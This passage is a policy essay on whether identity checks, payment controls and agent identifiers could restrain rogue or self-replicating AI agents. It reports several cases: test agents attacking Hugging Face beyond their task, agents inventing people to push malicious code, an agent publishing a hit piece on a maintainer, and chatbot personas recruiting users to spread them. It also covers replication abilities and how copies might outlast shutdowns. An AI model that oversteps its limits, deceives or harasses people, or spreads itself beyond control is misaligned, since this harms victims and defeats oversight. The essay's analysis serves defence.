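Some researchers think the word "rogue" is misleading for that reason. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the agents did what their training had taught them to do and that OpenAI's security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also advises OpenAI, calls the incident negligence. Both may be right, but the damage to a company like Hugging Face is the same whether an agent breaks in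 to get a better mark or out of ambition. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

The incident is weaker evidence about what an escaped model would do next. The agents had internet access for days, yet they did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing power, as an agent trying to outlive its test would have done. They also had a sponsor in one sense, because OpenAI knowingly gave them computers to run on, much as Alice gave BobClaw her card. The incident shows that frontier models can commit serious misconduct that no human has sponsored, but it does not show that they will try to survive without a sponsor.

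AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during another cyber test that summer. 吕 (2026), in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer spotted the code and refused it. AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law News. AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, so they did not escape.

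In September AISI ran similar tests in which a language model simulated the outside world, so the tests could do no real harm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such behaviour, but the result is still evidence against the hope that the problem will fade as OpenAI's models improve.

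All of these problems can also arise in agents with owners. An open model trained in a similar way could also learn to cheat, and its owner might not notice. Some owners will deliberately choose harmful goals, and AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. An escaped model's goals are therefore not reliably worse than a sponsored agent's. The argument from goals is strongest when combined with the capability gap, because if misconduct can arise in any model, it will be most dangerous in the strongest ones, which outsiders cannot sponsor.

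### Nobody to switch it off

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, told the Associated Press how an agent might move from its developer's hardware to a commercial provider's. "So now there's no one to turn you off," he said, because either the agent pays its own bill or whoever is paying doesn't know it is there.

OpenAI was able to shut down its agents in July, but it took a long time to act. On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged odd activity, which staff traced to an earlier run of the same kind of test. They decided that the run did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, worked out the next day that its own agents were probably responsible, and began to contain them. Having an owner offers little protection if the owner isn't watching,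 and a hobbyist running one agent in their spare time may watch less closely than OpenAI did.

But OpenAI could act once it understood what was happening, because the weights were on its own machines. If the agents had been running on rented hardware under their own accounts, OpenAI would have had to find the provider and persuade it to help. A sponsor has similar power while an agent depends on the sponsor's accounts. That power doesn't help if the sponsor wants the agent to go rogue, and it shrinks once copies have their own money and hosts. So having an owner matters most early on, when a call to a bank might still be enough to stop the agent.

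The threat of a lawsuit or prosecution may stop a person from launching an agent, but nobody can sue or imprison an escaped model. This helps explain why unsponsored agents worry people. The model's developer may still be answerable for it, though, and may be much easier to find than an anonymous owner. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. A court might not make a developer pay for everything an escaped model did, but the possibility gives developers a reason to prevent escapes. Liability does nothing to stop an agent that has already escaped, so somebody has to refuse to host it or take its money.

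### What RepliBench tested

An identity check can stop an unsponsored agent only if the agent fails it. *RepliBench*, which AISI published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to find out whether agents would fail. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines. It contains 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks. AISI tested seven leading models on them in a sealed environment, with simulated outside services where possible.

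Two of the evaluations concern identity. In one, the agent had to open an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification. In the other, it had to get a fictitious person past a simple mock KYC check.

The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of nine. This is a generous standard, because if attempts are independent, a model that fails 93% of the time still has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

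AISI's summary does not give a separate success rate for opening the cloud account, but it reports that the models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites and renting suitable machines. Every model failed the KYC evaluation. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using traditional finance "without human enablers", which is close to the view that identity checks constrain unsponsored agents. It also expected later models to score substantially higher on this evaluation, because the relevant technology had already improved since the test.

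The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 averaged less than 5% success, and by summer 2025 two models averaged more than 60%. These averages are little evidence about identity checks, because a model that scored zero on one evaluation and 66% on each of the other ten would still average 60%. The models are also more than a year old, and AISI's summer 2026 test suggests that newer ones are better at posing as people. But the people invented by the agent in that test had only ordinary online accounts, and no bank had verified them.

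### From a simulated check to a real one

A model that cannot fool a simple simulated check will probably not fool a bank, but failing the simulation does not always show inability. AISI saw some models recognize that they were in a simulation and refuse to continue, while others gave up early or said they had finished when they had done nothing. A more persistent model might have scored higher.

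A success would show less, because RepliBench's check evaluates an application only once. A real provider can compare the applicant with records held elsewhere, ask more questions a month later, and close an account it has already approved. It also has a reason to improve its check after each fraud. AISI cautions that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or would try to without being told.

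The real world may be easier for an agent in one respect, though. RepliBench has a single KYC check, while an agent at large could apply to many businesses and would need only one to accept it. It would therefore have to pass just the checks of the laxest seller with enough computing power, and no test of a model can show how lax those checks are.

### If open models catch up within months

Even if identity checks stop escaped models, open models will soon be able to replicate too, and willing owners can then supply the accounts. Suppose closed models become able to replicate on some date and open models seven months later. If successful escapes happen at a steady average rate of one every ten years, the chance of at least one during those seven months is about 6%, compared with about 44% at a rate of one a year. Unless escapes are frequent, checks on unsponsored agents will probably not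 change whether the first rogue agents have owners.

The events of July show how short the wait can be. According to Raschka's figures, no closed model available to the public reached 337 on the general index before 1 September. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public by then, so it had presumably scored lower. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, so less than four months after the attack began, anyone could download a model that was better on this index than one of the two models behind it. But the other model did most of the work in the attack and has no public score, and open models were further behind on cyber skills.

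A defender of the checks can answer that closed models will also have improved seven months later. At any given time, an escaped model could come from the newest generation, while owner-backed agents that hold their own weights would use models about half a year older. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. An escape would eliminate that time. An agent that arrives in July could do far more damage than an equally able agent that arrives the following February, after the software it would have attacked has been repaired.

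This is a good answer if most of the harm comes from a few agents that are ahead of everyone's defences, but a poor one if it comes from large numbers of ordinary agents committing fraud for years. AISI notes that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, and that people can keep copying it and running it on private machines. One escaped model would have to be very destructive to match the harm thousands of owners could do with older models over a decade.

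### If the agent can already break out

An agent that can defeat the security of a leading AI laboratory could probably also get past a sign-up form. In July the agents did not need to sign up. OpenAI found that they had used the login details of real customers of Hugging Face and other services, which they had come across exposed on the public internet. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats breaking into a machine as part of replication, and an agent that can do that does not need an account on the machine.

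Part of the difficulty is that only unusually capable models escape. A check that would stop nine out of ten of the models in use today may therefore stop far fewer of the escaped ones. If the skills needed to escape and to pass the check tend to go together, the check will stop the weak agents, which were never likely to escape, and let through the ones people are worried about.

However, an agent that can break into computers may not be able to pass identity checks. RepliBench's models could navigate cloud companies' websites and handle cryptocurrency payments, yet all of them failed the KYC evaluation. Breaking into a computer requires finding a flaw in software, and an agent can keep trying until something works. To pass a good identity check, it must match records that other organisations hold about a real person, and skill with software does not create those records. An agent could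 still impersonate somebody or find a human to help it, so the check makes access harder but not impossible.

Stolen access is also easier to lose than an account the agent opened itself. The real customer may notice the charges, and the company can cancel the login, as Hugging Face could once OpenAI told it which credentials the agents had found. A frontier model needs a lot of expensive hardware, and an owner is more likely to notice the loss of that hardware than of a few idle laptops. An agent that needs to keep running in one place for months therefore has good reason to become a paying customer, and it would then face whatever checks the seller makes.

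A check might also help by delaying the agent. Until an escaped model finds hardware to run its copied weights, it still depends on its developer's machines. If the developer notices and shuts those down first, there may be no agent left to finish applying to rent hardware. In July, OpenAI took about eight days from the start of the attack's peak to notice that something was wrong. A two-week wait before new customers could rent enough hardware to run such a model would have lasted longer than that, but a ten-minute check would not have.

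## The case that identity checks also restrain agents with owners

Some people reply to the argument from the willing owner that an identity check still restrains an agent after its owner has passed it, because the check leaves a record of who the owner is. Others can use that record for as long as the agent relies on the owner's accounts. A victim can sue the owner, and a prosecutor may be able to bring charges. A provider that finds one bad account can close the owner's other accounts too. One person can also hold only so many accounts, so an agent can't keep growing on a single person's identity.

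### What the owner stands to lose

Fear of being identified may stop some people from launching an agent. In the earlier illustration, where ten launches were expected, deterring half of the willing people would leave five expected launches, and the chance of at least one would still be over 99%. Even deterring nine in ten would only lower that chance to 63%. Deterrence has more effect if most willing people are incompetent or give up. If only one success was expected to begin with, deterring half of the willing people would lower the chance of at least one from 63% to 39%.

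A careless owner may need only a warning. If a host emailed Alice to say her account was running eleven servers, she would probably shut BobClaw down that evening. The host needs only an email address that she reads, so a passport check adds little. A verified identity matters more when the owner ignores the email and somebody has to go to court.

American law is unsettled on what would happen there. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that under the federal hacking law a person does the "accessing", not the AI agent. Techdirt noted that the challenge is working out which person. The law punishes intentional access, so a prosecutor might struggle to convict someone like Alice, who gave her agent a card for an errand and never imagined it would break into anything.

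Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, wrote in October that consumer-protection law covers what a company's autonomous agents do, although criminal hacking law may not be so broad. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes lawmakers and lawyers debating whether to use the hacking law, consumer regulation or a new statute. The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents.

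Most of this debate is about AI companies, which have money and a reputation to protect. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that liability works when a company owns the agent and fails when nobody does. A hobbyist falls in between, because a court could find them but they might have little money to pay damages.

### Twenty copies and one closure

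According to Qu and colleagues, a group of copies must start new copies faster than others can shut old ones down to survive. If each running copy starts an average of *s* new copies a week, and hosts shut down a share *d* of the running copies a week, the group changes by a factor of 1 + *s* − *d* each week, so it grows if *s* is larger than *d*. With *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.25, four copies become about 24 in eight weeks and about 1,300 in half a year.

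All of those copies need somewhere to run. Suppose the agent relies on one owner, who can open five accounts with room for four copies each. The group reaches 20 copies during the eighth week and stops growing. From then on, hosts shut down five copies a week, so the agent has room to start only five, although it could otherwise start ten. At that size, its start rate can't exceed the shutdown rate, however good it is at copying itself. To reach 1,300 copies, it would need 65 owners.

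The condition also concerns average rates, but a group's survival depends on whether it loses accounts one at a time or all at once. Suppose each of the five accounts has a 10% chance each month of doing something that makes the host close it. If the host can't tell that the accounts share an owner, it closes them separately. The chance of losing all five in the same month is then 1 in 100,000. Otherwise, the surviving copies can refill any replacement account the owner opens. If the host knows that the accounts share an owner, it can close all five as soon as it catches one, which leaves no copy to refill a new account. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41% a month, so the group lasts about two and a half months on average.

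The same arithmetic applies to a larger group. If 65 owners each have a 41% chance of being closed down in a given month, about 27 drop out every month, and the group shrinks unless at least 27 new people replace them. Its growth depends on how fast it gains owners compared with how fast providers ban them, and much less on how fast the software can copy itself.

Real limits are looser than this in some ways. Hosts often give new customers a small allowance and raise it as they pay their bills, so a patient or rich owner might be able to run far more than 20 copies. The owner's account with a model company is probably the tighter limit for an agent that copies only its text files. Sigil Wen's Conway Cloud avoided the per-owner limit, but whoever supplied Wen could have stopped all the agents by closing his account.

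A provider can close linked accounts only if it can see that they are linked. If the five accounts are with five companies that share no information, each company sees one customer running four copies and can remove only those four. The owner's bank may see more of the accounts. If one card pays for everything, blocking it stops payment for all five, although the copies might run until the next bills are due.

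Linked closure also makes mistakes more harmful. If a host wrongly flagged a small business's account, the business would lose all its accounts instead of one, and a bank's mistake could cut the business off from every supplier at once.

### Payments as a control point

Payments are an obvious place to restrain agents because so many providers depend on the same banks and card networks. Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations division, argues this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a Bank staff blog. The views there are the staff's own and not necessarily the Bank's.

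Denton starts from existing proposals to control AI through the chips used to train it. Chips suit that purpose because officials can count them, find them and deny people access to them, and because few companies make them. He argues that financial activity has the same features. Most payments pass through a small number of institutions that can observe and block them, and anti-money-laundering rules already oblige these institutions to do so. If agents come to rely on Visa, Stripe or the interbank messaging network SWIFT, withdrawing their access could work as a kill switch. Enforcement could be imperfect as long as it was centralised enough to make unwanted behaviour difficult.

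He suggests five possible rules. Agent-controlled wallets could require registration. Payment companies could tighten their control of the software interfaces that agents use. Regulators could restrict what an agent's wallet may buy, or cap the number or value of its payments. Institutions could flag unusual payments by agents and pass them to a human. Authorities could prepare powers to cut agents off in an emergency.

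Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling". AI researchers use "unhobbling" to mean improving a finished model without much more computing power, for example by giving it tools. Access to money is one such tool. Authorities could grant or withdraw it, or relax the rules if the fears turn out to be exaggerated.

A spending cap would restrain an agent in much the same way as the limit of 20 copies. Qu and colleagues' figures imply that a copy running on a cheap model costs $24 a day, so a cap of $100 a day for each owner would pay for four copies. But Denton's rules treat agents and humans differently, so they work only if the bank can tell which is spending. Many owners already give an agent their ordinary card, which makes its purchases look like theirs. The bank could still apply the limits it sets for human customers, but these are usually higher than anyone would choose for an unattended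 program.

Denton has two answers to the objection that agents could use cryptocurrency instead. First, most important economic activity, including hiring and procurement, still runs through regulated finance, so someone eventually has to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and regulators can watch the places where this happens. Second, even decentralised networks tend to develop large hubs, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers, which can become control points. He also cautions against dismissing cryptocurrency's potential to resist this kind of control.

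The first answer is stronger for an agent that an owner funds in pounds or dollars than for one that earns cryptocurrency and spends it directly on servers. In the second case, only the server company needs to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, to pay for electricity and staff. The exchange can identify that company but can't necessarily tell which of the company's customers was an agent. The answer about hubs is stronger in this case, because issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze coins held at a particular address, though they first have to learn which address belongs to the agent.

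### Identity checks on computing power

An agent also needs computers, and well before self-funding agents existed, researchers proposed that the companies renting them out check their customers' identities. Egan and Heim, who proposed such know-your-customer checks in 2023, argued that nobody can recall an exported chip, but a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses and suspend access at any time. American cloud companies then had no duty to verify customers before renting them advanced chips.

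Egan and Heim wanted the checks to start above a threshold, measured in total computing operations, that would catch developers training the most capable models but leave most customers alone. Providers would keep records and report customers who matched high-risk profiles to the government. They would also have to cooperate with one another to make evasion harder, and closing an owner's accounts at several companies would require the same cooperation. In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself, and they recommend ensuring that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

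That recommendation fits an escaped model better than an owner's agent, because the owner is a legitimate legal entity. The threshold is a bigger problem, because it was designed for training frontier models and a small group of copies would fall far below it. Egan and Heim also leave out the computing power needed to run finished models, which is all that an owner's agent uses.

The table shows what has happened in the United States since then.

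| Measure | Whom it concerns | What it does | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's cloud identity rule | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Would make companies and their resellers verify identity and certify compliance every year | Proposed January 2024; never completed, as far as public trackers show |
| Cloud Security Act | Suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Would let cloud companies report suspicions voluntarily | Introduced in Congress in June 2026 |
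| Interim rule on remote access | Companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo | Requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that give such companies large amounts of computing power | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which proposed the first measure, traces it to an executive order of January 2021. Public consultation closed on 29 April 2024. In spring 2026 Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the rule as "processing consultation". The trade association SIIA had objected that the checks might not deter malicious actors and could lead to evasion, higher costs and privacy problems, especially for smaller businesses.

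Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which is meant to stop China from renting chips it is not allowed to buy, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Reporting under the bill would be voluntary.

The interim rule is the only one of the three in force, and it would rarely affect an owner's agent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives its threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power, which is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A copy of the 500-billion-parameter model described earlier needs at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights, so 20 copies would need about 260. That is too few for the rule to apply, even if the owner were a Chinese company.

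So an American who rents ordinary servers from an American company in December 2026 faces whatever checks the company chooses to make, plus those the bank made before issuing the card, and none of these measures would change that.

### Tying an agent to a person

Checks on accounts identify the customer and leave open which agents belong to that customer. Several proposals try to add the missing connection.

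Dean Ball's proposal in Hyperdimensional is the most ambitious. He would give each agent a permanent, unique identifier, comparable to an American's Social Security number. When a person sends an agent to order a product or contact a business, everyone involved could see that it is an agent and whose it is. Agents without owners would have identifiers too. If one committed crimes, businesses could refuse to deal with it and authorities could freeze its money, while law-abiding ones could keep trading.

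Ball would keep anonymous speech legal, and suggests that a website could confirm that a user is human without learning who they are. But he thinks nobody should be able to open an anonymous cloud account with access to large-scale computing power. He also considers tying identifiers to model families, so that if copies of one model committed enough crimes, businesses would refuse every ownerless copy of it.

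Ball considers self-sovereign agents inevitable and doesn't expect any of this to prevent them. He opposes a ban because he thinks it would push agents that could have made money legally into crime. His scheme is meant to make agents traceable and give them a reason to behave. He admits that nobody is close to building it, and he doubts that the US government could build it alone, since many Americans distrust federal identification schemes.

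*How to Count AIs*, by two law professors and a philosopher, makes a similar legal proposal. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human, so a court can find the person who could have prevented the harm. But a person can't always control what an agent does, so the paper also proposes "thick" identity, which distinguishes one persistent AI actor from another so that the right one is penalized. Both are difficult to establish when an agent can start seventeen copies of itself and delete them twenty minutes later.

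Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its official actions would have no legal effect without a digital certificate. The certificate would be traceable to the human owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The company would also have assets that a court could seize, which gives the AIs running it a reason to avoid wrongdoing. This works only if agents need the legal economy. An owner who expects an agent to break the law has no reason to register a company for it, unless hosts and banks refuse unregistered agents.

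The financial industry calls a similar idea "know your agent". Gong's *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists it alongside monitoring, audit records and referral to a human as a way to keep delegated software accountable, and holds that the legal principal remains a person or institution. Such checks would be hardest to apply on decentralised financial networks, where, Gong notes, software can already trade without opening an account.

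If these identifiers worked, they would make linked closure much more effective, because a host could see that twenty agents shared an owner even if they used different accounts. The technical standards are still at an early stage. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes three groups discussing the problem at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. Afterwards, she asked why people want to identify agents at all, and what that would mean for the people the agents act for.

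### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent harmed someone who did not know who its owner was. The OpenClaw agent, called MJ Rathbun, proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post attacking his character, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

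Nobody claimed the agent at first. In his second post, *More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" and warned that one person with a hundred agents could do this to thousands of people. He asked readers to help analyse the agent's behaviour, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

*Forensics and More Fallout*, the third post, reports that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but no evidence of who had started it. Shambaugh asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. Anyone who claimed it could stay anonymous but would have to post a unique key from one of the agent's accounts.

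The operator came forward but stayed anonymous. According to Shambaugh's fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*, the operator published a statement on the agent's blog, which showed that its writer could control the blog. The statement included the file that defined the agent's personality. This file matched a version that the agent had posted, apart from some missing lines. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down, but no instruction to attack anyone.

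The rest of what the public knows about the operator is self-reported. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and said it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator also reported switching between models from several companies and mostly sending the agent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", but denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. He found some clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

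Fear of legal trouble did not stop this owner from launching the agent, or from leaving it running for six days after the attack. The companies that supplied the server and models may have known who was paying, but nothing in Shambaugh's account suggests anyone with the power to demand a name did so. Linked closure would also have been difficult. Shambaugh observed that the owner had spread the agent's work across several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

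Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to shut it down, and the owner deleted its virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* The owner also apologised, although Shambaugh thought the apology half-hearted. Public anger probably played a part, but it worked only because the owner was paying attention and cared enough to respond.

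Of the proposals above, Ball's would have helped most. Under his scheme, GitHub could have seen on the first day that the agent belonged to a particular person, and Shambaugh would have had somebody to complain to or sue. Denton's rules would probably have done nothing, since no unusual payment is known. Identity checks for large computing purchases would not have helped either, because an agent that rents its models needs only a small server.

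### Owners whom the checks don't reach

The MJ Rathbun case is one of several in which restraints on owners weaken. These restraints do not all fail together, as the table shows.

| The owner | Threat of legal action | Closing linked accounts | Account limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, in the same country | Works if the law holds owners responsible | Works | Work |
| Verified, in a country that won't cooperate | Weak | Works | Work |
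| Verified, but indifferent to punishment | Weak | Works | Work |
| Anonymous to the provider | Weak | Works only if the provider finds another link | Weak |
| No longer involved, but the agent still uses the owner's accounts | Too late to prevent the launch | Works | Work |
| No longer involved, and the agent has its own money and hosts | Too late to prevent the launch | Has nothing left to close | Do not apply |

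A foreign owner may be beyond a court's reach, but a cloud company can close the owner's account without a court's permission. Ball has also met people who intend to release agents on principle. Even if they are willing to go to prison for it, their agents will stop if a host closes their accounts.

Anonymity is a more serious problem for this view, because all of the restraints depend on knowing who the owner is. A provider that never verified its customers can't tell whether five accounts belong to one person or five. It can still look for similar behaviour across them, but any restraint then comes from monitoring, not from an identity check. An owner who wants to stay anonymous needs only one seller with lax checks, just as an escaped model does.

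Some agents will outlast their owner's involvement. Qu and colleagues object that the case for legal deterrence assumes "a clearly identifiable and continuously accountable owner". After a launch-and-detach, the owner may have lost interest or control. As the agent and its copies change their methods, it also becomes harder to show that a particular harm is the owner's fault. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds, and should still hold responsible the people who made its release possible or profited from it. They warn against giving such an agent full legal personality, because its backers could then blame it for harm they intended.

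But an agent has to survive until it can manage without its owner's accounts. Suppose that this takes six months. With five linked accounts and a 41% chance of closure each month, an owner's group of copies has about a 4% chance of lasting that long. With one account and a 10% monthly chance of closure, it has a 53% chance, so an agent that grows early is more likely to lose everything. However, if twenty owners independently try to grow quickly with five accounts each, the chance that at least one group survives is about 58%.

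## Whether an agent without an owner can find a human helper

An agent that starts without an owner may still find a human sponsor, whose name would get it through a KYC check. AISI's RepliBench tests suggested that models need such help to use banks, but did not show how hard it is to get.

People might help an agent because they believe in it or feel attached to it, because it pays them, or because it has misled them about whom they are helping. (Some of the people who want to launch agents themselves might also adopt an escaped one.)

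### Help from believers

Some people have already helped chatbot characters spread without being paid. In 2025, ChatGPT users encountered "spiral personas", characters adopted by the GPT-4o model that talked mystically about having awakened. Some of these characters persuaded users to share the prompts that produced them. Anyone who pasted such a prompt into ChatGPT could get a similar character, because OpenAI ran the same model for everyone.

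OpenAI ended this wave in stages. It first trained its models not to support awakened characters, then redirected suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite protests. Some users tried to move their characters to other models but usually got a poor likeness. The prompts are still available, and some of those users still want their companions back.

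These users were sponsors in a small way, since they knowingly let a persona use accounts in their own names. But sharing a prompt takes minutes and costs nothing, while keeping an escaped agent running would mean paying for its servers every month and dealing with the host's complaints. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some people would stay attached for that long, but nobody knows how many of them would also pay.

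The people behind the persona experiment of April 2026, described earlier, think the outcome depended on three things: OpenAI controlled the hardware and weights, it was willing to train its models against the personas, and no other developer offered them a refuge. With an open-weights model, no developer has that control. Devoted users could keep a persona running at home until they lost interest or ran out of money.

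Attachment to a chatbot can also accompany much more serious acts. The legal paper *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whose AI companion encouraged his plan in December 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, the judge accepted that the chatbot had influenced Chail but found that he had formed the intention before talking to it. The case is evidence that a chatbot can strengthen a vulnerable person's existing plan, which is easier than recruiting a stranger to a new one.

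### How much a persona can do for itself

In 2025 the personas depended on users because GPT-4o could write persuasive text but could not do complicated engineering. The April 2026 experimenters gave their persona better tools to see what would happen. It had access to fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's weights) and to a more capable assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The experimenters first fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it supported the persona. Sonnet then explained to the persona what fine-tuning could do and asked what a successor should keep. Sonnet used the answers to write a specification that included ten topics and ten behaviours. It then used the specification to write the user's side of 50 new conversations, while the persona wrote the replies. The experimenters fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on these conversations, and later Llama.

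In one test, each model rated seven descriptions of what it might be, on a scale from −2 to +2. Its score was its rating for the awakened persona minus the average of its other six ratings. With no prompt, unmodified GPT-4o scored −1.08 and the persona's successor scored +1.38, higher than the +0.88 for the version the researchers had designed. Llama's score rose only slightly, from +0.25 to +0.42.

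In another test, the original persona tried to pick its own answer from each of 50 pairs. When the other answers came from the successor with the persona's prompt, the original picked correctly 29 times. This is close to chance, although with so few pairs its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 71%. When the successor had no prompt, the original picked correctly 49 times out of 50. When unmodified GPT-4o had the prompt, the original chose that model's answers over its own 39 times out of 50. So on this test, most of the resemblance came from the prompt, which any user can copy, and very little from the training. The experimenters had rewritten the test's instructions after an earlier version led the persona to prefer exaggerated imitations of itself.

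The researchers supplied nearly everything else. They held the accounts, paid for the training, designed the procedure and gave the persona its task. The persona said what mattered to it and wrote sample replies. It never had to persuade anyone to help, so the experiment provides no evidence of how easily an agent could recruit people. It does suggest that a helper would need less skill than before. If an assistant like Sonnet can do the engineering, a persona could manage with a helper who has an account and a payment card but has never trained a model, and far more people fit that description than know how to train one.

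### Help for pay

The hiring platform RentAHuman opened in February 2026. An agent connected to it can post a task, choose a worker and release the payment when the work is done. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that the site showed publicly on 20 February. About a third (99) came through software channels rather than the website. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, so they were probably not typed by hand. But a person could still have written the script and decided what to ask for.

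The site reported 539,000 registered workers, but few of them got jobs. The listings offered 12,049 places, of which requesters had apparently filled 295, or about 2.4%. (The paper also gives a figure of 0.8%.) Nine listings, mostly social-media campaigns, accounted for 194 of the filled places, and listings that hired a single person accounted for only 42. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

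YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531. Of the 779 that offered a real task, 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, under only 20 displayed names. These labels are weak evidence of who was hiring, because users or the platform supply them. Demand had not spread to rival sites. In August, one had no open listings and another had four.

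None of these researchers identified a requester with no human behind it. Krook, for example, quotes a listing in which an agent that had an owner asked for somebody to bring "my human David" a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona.

An agent also needs money before it can hire anyone. Krook notes that on ordinary freelancing sites, a user must first give the agent card details or a login, so an agent without a sponsor can't use these sites to find one. An agent could get around this by paying in cryptocurrency, and RentAHuman's workers can list wallet addresses. But in February, 290 of the 303 listings gave their prices in dollars or euros.

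A hiring platform can also refuse to carry a listing. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and tested them on the February listings. The rules flagged 51 listings that the researchers had judged abusive and one harmless listing. The site had no such screening at the time. Better-disguised requests would be harder to catch, and screening for abuse would not stop an agent from getting ordinary, lawful help.

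### Errands and lasting support

A person who takes a photograph for $25, the median price on RentAHuman in February, is done once the photograph is delivered. Lending an agent an account is a much bigger commitment, because the lender remains answerable for the account as long as the agent uses it.

| What the helper does | Time involved | What the helper may have to answer for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
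| Takes a photograph or delivers a parcel | Minutes or hours | Usually nothing, unless the errand was part of a crime |
| Buys a computer and hands it over | About a day | Little, though the shop may have a record of the buyer |
| Houses and powers the computer | Months | Electricity bills, repairs and complaints about what it does |
| Lets the agent use an account | Months | Charges, abuse complaints and repeated identity checks |
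| Fronts a company | Years | Tax returns, company filings and perhaps the company's wrongdoing |

Most tasks on RentAHuman seem to be errands. YeckehZaare found that only 151 of the 779 tasks (19%) involved work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion. About 24% required workers to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account, but doing that once is very different from letting a stranger use the account for six months.

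A short errand can give an agent something lasting, such as a login to an account. But the account is in the helper's name, so the helper can prove this to the provider, take the account back and keep any money in it. The agent has no legal standing to sue. Regular payments would give the helper a reason to leave the account alone, but the agent would then have to keep earning, and it would depend on a continuing relationship rather than a single errand.

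The number of helpers an agent has at any time depends on how often they join and how long they stay. Suppose it recruits an average of two a month, at random times. If each stays for three months, it will have about six helpers on average and none on only about one day in 400. If each stays for two weeks, it will have one on average and none about 37% of the time. An agent whose helpers only run errands would therefore need to recruit much faster than one whose helpers stay.

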